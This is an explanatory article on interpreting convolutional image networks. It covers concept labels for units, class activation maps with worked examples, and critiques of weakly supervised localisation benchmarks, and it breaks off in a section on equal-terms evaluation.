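# Labelling neural network units with concepts and locating the evidence for a decision: Zhou et al. (2016), Dong et al. (2017) and the work that tested them

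## Units, feature maps and the first object detectors found in a scene network

A convolutional neural network is a program that takes the pixels of an image and outputs a score for each class on a fixed list, such as "bedroom" or "hen". Thousands of internal units compute the scores from the pixels. Training adjusts the units' numerical weights until the scores match the labels on a large collection of images, and nobody specifies what any single unit should respond to. Since about 2013, researchers have tried to make these networks understandable in two ways. One is to label individual units with concepts, such as "lamp" or "dog face". The other is to map the regions of an image that raised the score of one class. Both draw heavily on a 2014 finding by a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that a network it had trained to name scenes contained units that responded to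 objects.

### From pixels to a class score

A colour image enters the network as a grid of pixels, each with three numbers, one each for red, green and blue. A convolutional layer has a set of filters, which are small blocks of weights. *What are the Receptive, Effective Receptive, and Projective Fields of Neurons* (2017) gives the example of 5×5 filters. Each output of the first layer then depends on a block of 5×5×3 input values. The layer multiplies these 75 values by the filter's 75 weights, sums the products, adds a constant and, in most networks, replaces a negative result with zero. It then repeats the calculation with the filter at the next position.

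A filter's output is a grid of numbers called a feature map. A high number means that the filter's pattern is present at that place. A convolutional unit usually means one filter together with its feature map, though many papers say "neuron" or "channel". Filters in the second layer run over all the feature maps of the first, so their patterns are combinations of simpler ones, and later layers build on earlier ones in the same way. Pooling layers in between keep only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, which shrinks the grid.

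Each number in a feature map depends on a limited patch of the image, its receptive field. The theoretical receptive field is the largest patch that could affect the number, and it can be calculated from the sizes and spacing of the filters. It grows with depth. A unit in the first layer covers a few pixels, while a unit near the top may cover most of the image.

The final layer works on a list of numbers, the features, that the earlier layers have computed. Write $F_k$ for feature $k$. For every class $c$ the layer holds one weight per feature, $w_k^c$, and the score of the class is the weighted sum

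$$S_c = \sum_k w_k^c F_k .$$

A positive class weight makes the feature count for the class and a negative one makes it count against. The softmax then turns scores into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the total:

$$P_c = \frac{\exp(S_c)}{\sum_{j} \exp(S_j)} .$$

The softmax turns scores of 2, 1 and 0 for "bedroom", "hotel room" and "kitchen" into probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. Since the probabilities must add up to one, the probability of "bedroom" can rise just because the score of "kitchen" fell. Work on the evidence for a class therefore tends to study the score $S_c$ before the softmax.

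Researchers check whether a network has found an object by comparing regions. Intersection over union (IoU) measures how well two regions agree by dividing the area they share by the area they cover together. The regions are often bounding boxes, where a bounding box is the upright rectangle that just encloses an object. Suppose a person draws a 100×100-pixel box around a dog, and a program proposes a box of the same size 50 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 5,000 pixels and together cover 15,000, so the IoU is one third. Benchmarks commonly require at least 0.5, so the proposed box would fail even though half of it overlaps the correct one.

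### What a unit responds to, and what raised a score

Suppose a scene network labels a photograph "bedroom", and one of its units is highly active where a bedside lamp stands. Finding out what that unit responds to in general requires many images. Researchers collect the ones that activate it most and look for what they have in common. This gives the unit a name that applies whichever image the network is processing.

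One can also ask why a particular photograph got a high score for "bedroom". The answer is a map of that image for that class, and the map for "hotel room" would look different. The map can't be worked out from the units' labels, nor the labels from the map. A unit may respond to lamps very reliably yet have almost no influence on "bedroom", and a region may raise the score through dozens of units that nobody could label.

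Earlier techniques had produced images for both purposes, but a person still had to interpret them. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, attached a "deconvolutional" network that runs the layers in reverse to trace a single activation back to the pixels that caused it. Activation maximisation needs no photograph. As *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) describes it, the technique adjusts the colours of an image's pixels until the image activates a chosen unit as strongly as possible. Simonyan and colleagues (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used the same method to maximise class scores.

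### A network trained only on scenes

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, wanted to name and count what a network's units detect. (The paper appeared at a 2015 conference, and later work often cites it by that year.) They chose scenes because scenes are made up of things people have names for, such as the bed, lamp, cabinet and walls of a bedroom. It is harder to predict which parts the units of a face-recognition network should pick out, because the parts useful for recognition, perhaps the top two thirds of a face, may be quite different from the parts with names, such as the eyes, nose and mouth.

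The group trained one network, Places-CNN, on 2.4 million images from 205 scene categories, with no labels for the objects in the images. They compared it with ImageNet-CNN, a network of the same design trained on images labelled with 1,000 object categories. Both networks have five convolutional layers of 96 to 384 units each. The pooled output of the fifth layer, called pool5, has 256 units, each with a 6×6 feature map. Two layers of 4,096 units each (fc6 and fc7) come between pool5 and the class scores.

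One experiment ran ImageNet-CNN and Places-CNN on about 200,000 images, roughly half centred on objects and half showing scenes, and collected the 100 images that produced the highest average activation in each layer. At pool2, near the bottom, the networks had similar preferences, with object pictures making up 55% of the top images for ImageNet-CNN and 47% for Places-CNN. At fc7, near the top, the figures were 78% and 24%. Low layers therefore appear to be general-purpose, while high layers are more specific to the training task.

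Another experiment tested what a scene image must retain for the network to classify it correctly. Starting from a correctly classified image, the group removed one segment at a time, always choosing the one whose removal least lowered the score for the correct class, and stopped when the network got the class wrong. When they used segments that people had outlined and named, they could list the objects that remained. The bed remained in 87% of the reduced bedroom images, while walls remained in 28% and windows in 21%. Paintings remained in 81% of the art galleries and bookcases in 96% of the bookstores. These results are evidence about how regions affect scores, but they don't show whether any particular unit stands for a bed.

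### Measuring where a unit looks

The group then studied individual units by running the same 200,000 images through the network and keeping, for each unit, the images that activated it most. These top-activating images are still the usual starting point for naming a unit. A whole photograph contains too much to show what the unit responds to, so the next step was to find the part of each image that activated it.

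Zeiler and Fergus had slid a grey square across an image and recorded how the activations changed. Zhou and colleagues used patches of random pixel values instead of grey, as *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) notes. They placed 11×11-pixel patches on a grid, three pixels apart, which gave about 5,000 altered copies of each image. They fed every copy to the network and measured how far the unit's activation moved from its original value. These differences, plotted by patch position, form a discrepancy map, in which large values mark the places that the unit's response depended on. They then centred each map on the location of the unit's peak activation and averaged the maps over the top images to obtain a measured receptive field for the unit.

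The measured receptive fields were much smaller than the theoretical ones, especially in deeper layers. Each figure below is the side of a square, in pixels.

| Layer | Theoretical | Measured, Places-CNN | Measured, ImageNet-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| pool1 | 19 | 17.8 | 17.9 |
| pool2 | 67 | 37.4 | 36.7 |
| conv4 | 131 | 60.0 | 60.4 |
| pool5 | 195 | 72.0 | 70.3 |

At pool5, a typical Places-CNN unit depended on about a seventh of the area that could have affected it. Receptive field size varied a good deal between units (the standard deviation at pool5 was 20 pixels) but hardly at all between the networks, which suggests that it depends more on architecture than on the training images.

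Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, later supplied a mathematical reason. A pixel influences a unit through paths that run up the layers, and central pixels have more paths than pixels at the edge. Take a one-dimensional stack of four layers whose filters are two pixels wide, with all weights equal to one. Five input pixels can reach the top unit, and they do so by 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1 paths. The middle pixel thus has six times the influence of an outer one. With more layers these binomial coefficients approach a bell curve, whose width grows with the square root of the number of layers, while the theoretical field grows with the number itself. The derivation covers simplified networks with uniform or random weights, and Luo and colleagues found that training can enlarge the field, so it explains the direction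 of the result in the table better than the exact sizes. (Terminology is a trap here. Luo and colleagues use "effective receptive field" for the region with a noticeable influence; *What are the Receptive, Effective Receptive, and Projective Fields of Neurons* applies the same phrase to everything that could possibly have one.)

### Asking people for names

Zhou and colleagues used the measured receptive fields to crop each top image to the region that excited the unit. They showed 60 of these segmented images per unit to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each worker described the common theme in their own words, marked the images that did not fit it, and assigned the theme to one of six groups: simple elements and colours, textures and materials, regions and surfaces, object parts, objects, or scenes. To check that workers were paying attention,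 the researchers also included three images with strongly negative responses, which workers had to reject before submitting.

A unit's precision is the share of images that fitted its theme. Among the pool5 units in Places-CNN, one labelled "lamps" had a precision of 84%, one labelled "legs" had 96%, and one labelled "pool table" had 70%. In each layer, about 60% of units had a precision above 75%, and the group used only those to compare layers. In the lower layers, workers mostly named simple elements and colours. The share of units labelled as objects or scenes grew in higher layers and was larger in Places-CNN than in ImageNet-CNN, which had more units for object parts. The paper charts these shares for each layer but does not print the values.

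Zhou and colleagues write that 115 of the 256 pool5 units in Places-CNN did not detect objects, which leaves 141 (55%) that did. Zhou's later slides, *Understand and Leverage the Internal Representations of Convolutional Neural Networks*, give 151 for Places-CNN (59%) and 59 for ImageNet-CNN (23%). The difference of ten units matters less than what was counted as an object. If about 60% of the 256 units met the precision threshold, that is about 154 units, and they included detectors for legs and oceans as well as for lamps. If the 141 or 151 object detectors had all met the threshold, few of the 154 would be left to detect anything else. The object count therefore probably includes units below the threshold, and the published list of objects certainly includes grass and road, which the workers' scheme treated as surfaces. "More than half the units detect objects" is therefore a generous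 reading. The contrast between 151 and 59 is more reliable, and it is also more surprising, because ImageNet-CNN was the network trained on object labels.

The names have limits. Workers saw only the images that excited a unit most, so a precision of 84% for "lamps" means that the unit's strongest responses were mostly to lamps. It does not mean that the unit responds to most lamps, or that its weaker responses are to lamps at all. Each worker also judged the images against a theme they had come up with themselves. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) tested the old labels on new raters in *Network Dissection*, which also automated the naming by measuring overlap with annotated concepts. The raters saw 15 images per unit, with the active patches highlighted, and answered whether the label described most of them. Labels for high-level units were fairly reliable. The raters accepted 194 of 256 (76%)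 in the fifth convolutional layer, but only 126 of 256 (49%) in the second.

### Why objects, and how well the units find them

An object's usefulness for telling scenes apart predicts its number of pool5 units better than its frequency does. Zhou and colleagues compared the two on 8,220 images from the SUN database, in which people had outlined and named the objects. Across object classes, the number of units for an object had a correlation of 0.54 with how often the object occurs, and 0.84 with the number of scene categories for which it is the most informative clue, which they calculated from the human annotations alone. This fits the training, which used only scene labels. Useful objects had several units each: 15 for buildings, nine for people and six for lamps, with each lamp unit detecting a different type of lamp.

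The group also used the annotations to test how well units locate their objects. It treated a unit's active area as a proposed outline of its object and computed the Jaccard index (another name for IoU), which was 24.6% for beds, 14.6% for buildings and 4.2% for wardrobes. Average precision, which is high when a unit's strongest responses fall on true cases, was 81.1% for beds but only 12.7% for wardrobes. So the best units respond well to their object but match its outline poorly, and the weaker ones do neither especially well. Some of the shortfall must come from the coarse 6×6 grid. The group left open what the 115 remaining units do, suggesting incomplete learning or a parallel code of textures and parts.

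A unit that detected beds perfectly would still not explain a "bedroom" score in this network. The two layers of 4,096 units between pool5 and the scores mix all positions together, so no class weight applies directly to a feature map. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) removed those layers in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, which allowed them to produce the class activation map.

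## Class activation maps: Zhou et al. (2016)

A class activation map (CAM) is a grid of numbers that shows how much each position in a network's last feature maps added to the score of one class. Zhou and colleagues obtained it by using only two steps between those feature maps and the class scores. Global average pooling reduces each feature map to its average, and then a single layer of weights combines the averages into a score for each class. Their paper first circulated in 2015 and appeared at a conference in 2016.

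*Network In Network* (2013) had already used this pooling step. Its last convolutional layer has one feature map per class, and the average of each map goes straight into the softmax. Pooling replaced large fully connected layers, whose many weights make a network prone to overfitting, with a step that has no weights to train. Each feature map could also show roughly where its class was in the image. The networks in Zhou et al. end instead in 1,024 units that all classes share, so no single feature map belongs to "hen" or "barbell". The class activation map combines the feature maps of these shared units into one map for each class.

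### Splitting a score over the grid

Write $f_k(x,y)$ for the activation of unit $k$ at position $(x,y)$ in the last feature grid. Pooling adds up the positions, which gives the feature

$$F_k = \sum_{x,y} f_k(x,y).$$

(Strictly, this is a sum and not an average. The two differ only by the number of grid cells, a constant that the class weights can absorb.) The score of class $c$ is, as before, the weighted sum of these features. Written out in full, it adds up the products $w_k^c f_k(x,y)$ over every unit and every position. The order of addition makes no difference, so the two sums can change places. Adding up the units first, at each position, gives

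$$S_c = \sum_{x,y} \Big( \sum_k w_k^c f_k(x,y) \Big).$$

The sum in brackets is the class activation map:

$$M_c(x,y) = \sum_k w_k^c f_k(x,y), \qquad S_c = \sum_{x,y} M_c(x,y).$$

Take a network with two units and a 2×2 grid. On one image the feature maps are

$$f_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad f_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix},$$

so both features equal 4. Class A has weights of 1 and 0.5, and its score is 4 + 2 = 6. Class B has weights of −0.5 and 1, and its score is −2 + 4 = 2. The maps are

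$$M_A = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 0.5 & 1.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad M_B = \begin{pmatrix} -1.5 & -0.5 \\ 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The cells of the first add up to 6 and those of the second add up to 2. The same two feature maps thus produce a different map for each class. Zhou and colleagues show this with a photograph of a domed building, where the map for "dome" is strongest on the round upper part and the map for "palace" is strongest on the flat lower part.

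The bottom-right cell in the example adds 1.5 to the score of A, so it would be lit up on a map for that class. But it adds 3 to the score of B, and in the contest between the two it favours B. To find what separated the classes, one has to subtract the maps:

$$M_A - M_B = \begin{pmatrix} 4.5 & 1.5 \\ -0.5 & -1.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

These cells add up to 4, the lead of A over B.

The zero point of a single map is also partly arbitrary. Adding 0.5 to both classes' weights for unit 1 raises both scores by 2 and leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, but the top row of B's map changes from −1.5 and −0.5 to zero in both cells. A negative cell is therefore weak evidence that something in the image counted against a class, unless the maps of the other classes confirm it.

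### What the equation proves

The equation holds for every image and every set of weights. The map accounts for the whole score if the final layer has no bias (a constant that it adds to each class's score). Zhou and colleagues set the bias to zero because it made little or no difference to accuracy. Karjauv (2026), in *Rethinking Global Average Pooling*, restates the equation with the bias included. Applying the final layer, with its bias, to each grid cell separately gives cell scores whose average equals the image's score. The bias adds the same constant to every cell, so it does not change the pattern of the map. The result still matters because many modern image classifiers use global average pooling.

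However, the identity applies to grid cells, not to the pixels a viewer sees. Each cell's value depends on its whole receptive field, which may cover much of the image. Software enlarges the map to fit the photograph by interpolating between cell centres. The enlarged map looks smooth and detailed, but interpolation adds no information about where in a receptive field the evidence lay.

Zhang and Günther (2026), in *FAME*, tested whether a cell depends on the pixels beneath it. They altered an image in small steps to push the activations in one cell towards zero, then mapped which pixels had changed. In a photograph of a bear, some cells of the deep network ResNet101 depended on a small part such as the head or an ear, while others depended on large areas of body and background. In deep face-recognition networks, cells in the top row depended mainly on the centre of the face. In a shallower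 face network, cells corresponded more closely to the pixels beneath them. Zhang and Günther conclude that enlarged maps are unreliable for deep networks, though they support this with example images rather than a count over many images.

Karjauv measured a related problem in five classifiers by computing which class scored highest in each cell, using boxes that people had drawn to separate the object's cells from the background. Two of the networks, Swin and MaxViT, contain attention layers, which exchange information between distant positions. In these two, the correct class scored highest in at least one background cell in about 90% of images. This fell to between 36% and 38% when the object was hidden, so much of the evidence in the background cells must have come from the object. The three convolutional networks showed a smaller drop, from between 35% and 55% to between 25% and 35%.

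Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, trained a network that could not use the lower part of the image, and most CAM-family methods still gave that part positive scores. Their mathematical analysis concerns Grad-CAM, a later method for other architectures, so it does not contradict the identity. But their findings are a good reason not to read a bright area as proof that the pixels there mattered.

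The identity also takes each of the last feature maps $f_k$ as given. If the cell over a dog's head has a high value, the map can't show whether the fur, the shape of the ears or a collar activated the units there.

### Rebuilding three networks

Zhou and colleagues applied the method to AlexNet, VGGnet and GoogLeNet, three networks for the 1,000 object classes of ILSVRC, an annual image-recognition contest based on ImageNet. AlexNet and VGGnet end in fully connected layers, which the group removed. GoogLeNet already had global average pooling, but its final grid was only 7×7. The group found that maps with finer grids located objects better, so it also removed some later layers. This left a 13×13 grid in AlexNet and a 14×14 grid in VGGnet and GoogLeNet. On an image 224 pixels wide, each cell is 16 pixels wide in a 14×14 grid and 32 pixels wide in a 7×7 grid.

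The group added to each shortened network a convolutional layer with 1,024 units and 3×3 filters, followed by the pooling and a softmax layer. It then trained the networks further on the 1.3 million ILSVRC training images. Training from scratch gave similar results. Removing the fully connected layers made the networks much smaller, with 90% fewer parameters for VGGnet, but also somewhat less accurate. The table gives the percentage of validation images that each network got wrong. An image counts towards top-1 error if the network's highest-scoring label is wrong, and towards top-5 error if none of its five highest-scoring labels is correct.

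| Network | Top-1, original | Top-1, modified | Top-5, original | Top-5, modified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 42.6 | 51.1 | 19.5 | 26.3 |
| AlexNet with two further layers | 42.6 | 44.9 | 19.5 | 20.9 |
| VGGnet | 31.2 | 33.4 | 11.4 | 12.2 |
| GoogLeNet | 31.9 | 35.0 | 11.3 | 13.2 |

The paper describes the usual loss in accuracy as 1–2%. That fits the top-5 results, except for AlexNet's, but the top-1 losses were larger, at 2.2 points for VGGnet, 3.1 for GoogLeNet and 8.5 for AlexNet. Adding two more convolutional layers before the pooling recovered most of AlexNet's loss. Getting a CAM from a network with fully connected layers meant rebuilding and retraining it, and the map then explained the new network, not the original.

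### From a map to a box

ILSVRC also had a localisation task, in which a program had to name an object and draw a box around it. To turn a map into a box, Zhou and colleagues kept only the regions with values above 20% of the map's maximum, then drew a bounding box around the largest connected region.

In the 2×2 example, each map has a maximum of 3, so the 20% cut-off is 0.6. For class B, the two cells in the bottom row are above the cut-off, and the box covers that row. For class A, three adjoining cells are above it, and the smallest rectangle around them is the whole grid, including the cell with 0.5, which is below the cut-off. A different cut-off can give a different box from the same map, and the identity gives no reason to choose 20% over 10% or 40%.

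For the top-5 measure, the program gets five guesses, each a class with a box. At least one must have the right class and a box that matches the annotated one well enough. The networks had trained on image labels alone, which makes this weakly supervised localisation. Zhou and colleagues compared their maps with those of Simonyan and colleagues, who used backpropagation to compute how strongly a small change in each pixel would affect the class score. The errors on the validation set, in percent, were:

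| Source of the box | Top-1 error | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| CAM, modified GoogLeNet | 56.4 | 43.0 |
| CAM, modified VGGnet | 57.2 | 45.1 |
| CAM, original GoogLeNet | 60.1 | 49.3 |
| CAM, AlexNet with two further layers | 63.8 | 49.5 |
| CAM, modified AlexNet | 67.2 | 52.2 |
| CAM, Network in Network | 65.5 | 54.2 |
| Backpropagation, GoogLeNet | 61.3 | 50.6 |
| Backpropagation, VGGnet | 61.1 | 51.5 |
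| Backpropagation, AlexNet | 65.2 | 52.6 |

The modified GoogLeNet did best at localization, although it classified images less accurately than the original. Zhou et al. attribute the gain to the finer grid, which is plausible, but the two networks also differ in their layers. Their claim that their networks outperformed all the baselines is too broad. By top-1 error, the modified AlexNet did worse than backpropagation on the ordinary AlexNet, probably because it classified images much less accurately.

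The modified GoogLeNet's 43.0% localisation error includes both classification errors and bad boxes. The network missed the correct class in all five guesses on 13.2% of images, and these count as localisation failures regardless of the map. Bad boxes account for the remaining 29.8 points. So when the correct class was among the network's guesses, the box was wrong about a third of the time (29.8 out of 86.8).

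On the separate test set, the modified GoogLeNet had a top-5 error of 42.9%. Zhou et al. lowered this to 37.1% by submitting a tight and a loose box for each of the two most likely classes and one loose box for the third. This left out the fourth and fifth classes but allowed more attempts at the box. They chose this rule because it helped on the validation set, so the annotated boxes had some influence on the result even though the network never trained on them.

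Zhou and colleagues compare their 37.1% error with the 34.2% of a fully supervised AlexNet, which was trained on boxes. The result was striking at the time, but they used GoogLeNet, a much better classifier than AlexNet. They acknowledge that the comparison is less favourable within the same architecture, where fully supervised GoogLeNet had an error of 26.7%. That is 10.4 points lower than their error with the extra box rule and 16.2 points lower than their error without it. Later studies questioned how the field had measured progress on this task.

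### Average or max pooling

Oquab and colleagues had earlier used global max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in a map. Their method could find a point on an object but not the object's extent. Zhou and colleagues argue that averaging encourages a network to find all the discriminative parts, because every cell with a low value pulls the average down. Under max pooling, low values elsewhere have no effect once one part produces a strong response.

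In the example, raising the top-right cell of $f_1$ from 1 to 2 increases the score of class A by 1 when the cells are summed, but has no effect when the maximum is used, because the largest value in the map is still 3. Training adjusts weights according to their effect on the score, so under max pooling only the strongest position of each map would contribute to training. *Object-Extent Pooling for Weakly Supervised Single-Shot Localization* (2017) gives the same reasoning in terms of gradients. It adds that because averaging spreads the training signal evenly, the map could also grow to cover background that often appears with the object.

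To test their claim, Zhou and colleagues trained the modified GoogLeNet with max pooling instead of averaging. Its top-5 localisation error was 45.26%, against 43.00% with averaging. This difference of 2.26 points is in the predicted direction, but the max-pooling network was also slightly worse at classification (13.9% error against 13.2%). When the images it misclassified are excluded for each network, the advantage of averaging shrinks to about 1.6 points, or about 0.8 by the top-1 measure. The paper reports no repeated training runs to show how much these figures vary by chance. The argument about training signals is sound, but this experiment gives it only modest support.

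Later papers disagree on whether averaging makes objects appear too large or too small. *Seed, Expand and Constrain* (2016), which trained networks to outline objects, reports that average pooling often overestimates their size and max pooling often underestimates it. In *Rethinking Class Activation Mapping for Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, Bae, Noh and Kim found that boxes from CAMs are typically too small, and attributed this partly to the averaging.

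In their example, one unit responds to a bird's head and another to its body. The peaks are about equally high, but the head is small, so its average is only 2.5, while the body's is 9.9. Training compensates by setting the class weights to 0.04 and 0.01, so that each unit contributes about 0.1 to the score. But in the map, the weights multiply individual cells rather than averages, so the head is roughly four times as bright as the body. A cut-off based on the map's maximum can then remove much of the bird. Bae and colleagues changed the pooling to average only the cells above a certain fraction of each map's peak. With VGG16, a version of VGGnet, this alone raised the share of birds with a correct box from 53.7% to 64.1% when the program was given the species.

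The two findings are less contradictory than they seem. A network that outlines objects assigns every position to the object or the background, so a training signal that reaches the surroundings tends to enlarge the predicted object. The cut-off for the CAM box is set relative to the brightest spot, so one very bright part, such as a head, shrinks the box. The size of a box therefore depends on both the pooling and the cut-off.

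Averaging can also hide a small object altogether, because the rest of the grid may dilute a strong response in a few cells. Karjauv looked for such cases in ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that standard classifiers get wrong. The five networks classified only 3.8% to 23.3% of the images correctly, but in 30.6% to 56.9% the right class scored highest in at least one cell. This test is lenient, because only one cell has to be right, and nobody could tell which cell to trust without knowing the answer. Still, the results suggest that some of the failures arise in the pooling step, after the earlier layers have picked up evidence for the correct class.

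### Cropping birds

Zhou and colleagues tested CAM on CUB-200-2011, a set of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. Telling similar species apart depends on small details, so a close crop helps. The group trained a linear classifier on pooled features from the modified GoogLeNet. Its accuracy was 63.0% on whole images, 67.8% when the group used CAM boxes to crop both the training and the test images, and 70.5% with crops from human-drawn boxes.

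The automatic crops thus raised accuracy by 4.8 points, compared with 7.5 for human boxes. Yet only 41.0% of the CAM boxes reached an IoU of 0.5 with the annotated box, against 5.5% for chance. A crop evidently doesn't need to frame the whole bird to be useful. A box around the head and breast may fail the overlap test and still remove most of the distracting background. One would expect such boxes from a map that marks discriminative regions, and cropping is a better use for such a map than a contest to outline objects.

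### Scenes, actions, text and questions

Zhou and colleagues also tested whether the maps would work for tasks the network had not been trained on. They froze the network's features and trained a new linear classifier for each task. A linear classifier has one weight per feature, so its weights can replace the softmax weights in the formula for the map.

On eight collections of scenes, objects, actions and events, the features did about as well as those of the original GoogLeNet. Accuracy on 397 scene categories was 51.3%, against 51.7% for GoogLeNet and 42.6% for AlexNet. On 40 human actions, the three figures were 70.6%, 72.0% and 54.9%. These figures measure the classifier, not the maps. The paper gives examples of maps that highlight a toothbrush for "brushing teeth", a mop for "cleaning the floor", and a pan and bowl for "cooking", but readers can't tell how often the maps were this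 apt.

Zhou et al. took 4,675 images from ten scene categories, in which people had outlined all the objects, and recorded which objects most often overlapped the bright regions. The paper gives results for two categories. In dining rooms, walls, chairs, floors and tables are nearly always present, but the objects that overlapped the bright regions most often were tables (0.96), chairs (0.85), chandeliers (0.80) and plates (0.73). In bathrooms, walls and floors were the most frequent objects, but neither was among the top six for overlap, and sinks, faucets and countertops ranked highest. The overlap figure for sinks (0.84) exceeds the share of bathrooms that have one (0.77), so it cannot be a share of all bathroom images. These results agree with the group's earlier finding that a network can recognise a bedroom more easily without its walls than without its bed. However, the experiment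 had no separate test set, so the classifier had trained on the same images.

The remaining demonstrations rest on pictures alone:

- **Phrases.** The group trained detectors for phrases such as "view out of window" on images whose captions contained them, with random images as the contrast. The maps picked out plausible regions.
- **Text.** A text detector learned from 350 Google Street View images with writing in them and a random set of outdoor scenes without. Its maps landed on the writing in the examples shown. A classifier could also have told the two sets apart by the look of Street View photographs, and a few good examples can't rule that out.
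- **Visual questions.** The group added the maps to a simple system that answers questions about images, such as "What is the color of the horse?" The system scored 55.89% on a standard test, which measures its answers. Nobody scored the regions.

### The units behind a class

The class weights also show which units contribute most to a class. Zhou and colleagues call these class-specific units. In two versions of the extended AlexNet, one trained on objects and one on scenes, they ranked the units by softmax weight and displayed the top three for a few classes. They illustrated each unit with crops from the images that activated it most, as in their study of scene networks. The important units for "Lakeland terrier" included detectors for a dog's face and for body fur. Those for "living room" detected sofas, tables and fireplaces, and those for "classroom" detected blackboards, chairs and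 tables.

The group inferred from this that the network learns a "bag of words". The term comes from text analysis, where a program may classify a document by counting its words and ignoring their order. The comparison is exact for pooling, which discards positions, so one could shuffle the cells of every feature map without changing any score. Arrangement can still matter inside a receptive field, because a unit may respond to an eye above a beak but not to the two side by side.

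The other half of the claim is that each unit is a "word" with its own meaning. The evidence for this is thin. Zhou et al. show only three of the many units for each of six classes, and readers must name them by looking at the crops. Choosing the units by weight is also questionable, because a unit's contribution to the score on a given image is its weight times its pooled activation, $w_k^c F_k$. In Bae and colleagues' bird example, the head unit has four times the weight of the body unit, yet both contribute the same amount.

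The score is the sum of these products over all units and positions. Adding them across units at each position gives the class activation map, and adding them across positions for each unit gives that unit's contribution. For class A in the example, the map has cells of 3, 1, 0.5 and 1.5, and the two units contribute 4 and 2, so both add up to 6. If the units have reliable labels, their contributions can be read as an explanation in words, with so much of the score coming from the "sofa" unit and so much from the "fireplace" unit.

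The slides *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations*, by Zhou, Bau and colleagues, combine class weights with unit labels in this way. They show the most active units for photographs that a network classified as "walking the dog" and "reading", and for a picture of gardening that it misclassified as "cutting vegetables". For such a mistake, the labels could suggest which pattern caused the error, while a map would show only its location. The slides present single cases and do not test whether removing the named units would have changed the classification.

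## How well class activation maps find whole objects

A network can recognise a duck by its head alone, but a bounding box has to enclose the whole animal, so boxes drawn from class activation maps are often too small. Much of the work on weakly supervised localisation after 2016 tried to spread the map over the rest of the object. The reported share of images with both the right class and an adequate box rose quickly, from 49.4% to 62.3% on the bird photographs of CUB-200-2011 and from 43.6% to 48.7% on ImageNet. In *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right*, Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020) compared five of the new methods with plain CAM under equal conditions and found almost no improvement.

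### Five ways to widen the map

All five methods still locate the object from a class activation map, but they change the training so that the network cannot rely on a single distinctive part of the object.

Hide-and-Seek (2017) divides each training image into a grid and hides random squares. When a duck's head is hidden, the network has to recognise the animal by something else. CutMix (2019) instead fills the gap with a patch from another training image and mixes the two labels in proportion to the area each image occupies.

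ACoL (adversarial complementary learning, 2018) puts two classifiers on top of the same network. It uses the first classifier's map to find the strongest region, erases that region from the feature maps, and trains the second classifier on what is left. ADL (attention-based dropout layer, 2019) needs only one classifier. In some training steps it blanks out the strongest region, and in others it multiplies the feature maps by an importance map to help the network classify.

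SPG (self-produced guidance, 2018) creates extra training labels without erasing anything. It uses two cut-offs to divide the network's own maps into object, background and an uncertain area in between, then treats the object and background areas as if a person had marked them.

### Why image labels are not enough

Choe and colleagues first argue that the task has no reliable solution when only whole images are labelled. Suppose that 60% of the patches showing webbed feet come from photographs of ducks (the rest come from photographs of geese and gulls), and that 80% of the patches showing water come from photographs of ducks. A program that had learned these probabilities perfectly would score feet at 0.6 and water at 0.8, so any cut-off low enough to keep the feet would also keep the water.

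The general condition concerns the ratio

$$\alpha = \frac{p(\text{duck} \mid \text{feet})}{p(\text{duck} \mid \text{water})},$$

which is 0.75 in this example. Choe and colleagues prove that if a map's scores equal these probabilities, a cut-off that separates object from background perfectly exists only when the ratio is at least 1 for every pairing of an object patch with a background patch. Their own illustration is that duck photographs contain more water than feet. That is not quite sufficient, because feet that appeared only in duck photographs would be a perfect clue however rare they were. What matters is how strongly each patch points to the class.

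One remedy is to add pictures of lakes without ducks. If these brought the figure for water down to 30%, a cut-off of 0.5 would work. The paper also concludes that no weakly supervised method can succeed when the condition fails, but the proof covers only methods that score patches by class probability. A method with other information about what belongs to an object could still succeed.

In practice, researchers had used location labels to choose their settings. The Hide-and-Seek paper chose its cut-off after "observing a few qualitative results", the SPG paper searched over a grid of values, and others compared settings on the test images, whose boxes were supposed to be used only for the final score. The cut-offs also differed between papers. CAM used 20%, while CutMix used 15% and first rescaled each map so that its lowest value was zero.

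The choice of cut-off can make a new method look better than an old one. If a map has a value of 1 on a duck's head and 0.15 on its body, a cut-off of 0.2 gives a box that covers only the head. A new method that raises the body's value to 0.25 gives a box that covers the whole duck, but so would the old map with a cut-off of 0.1. In Choe and colleagues' examples, Hide-and-Seek and ACoL do spread the map over the body, but their boxes are not much better than CAM's when each method uses its best cut-off.

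### A comparison on equal terms

The group divided each of three datasets into a large training set with image labels only, a small set with location labels for choosing settings, and a test set. For the small sets, it drew new boxes on 10,000 ImageNet-style images (ten per class) and 1,000 bird photographs from Flickr (about five per species). The third dataset, which covers 100 classes from OpenImages, has object outlines instead of boxes, and its small set has 25 images per class.

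To separate localisation from classification, the group gave every method the correct class and scored only the map. For boxes, the measure is the share of images whose box reaches an IoU of 0.5 with the annotated one, at the cut-off $\tau$ that suits the method best:

$$\text{MaxBoxAcc} = \max_{\tau} \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\,\text{IoU}(\text{box}_n(\tau), B_n) \geq 0.5\,\big].$$

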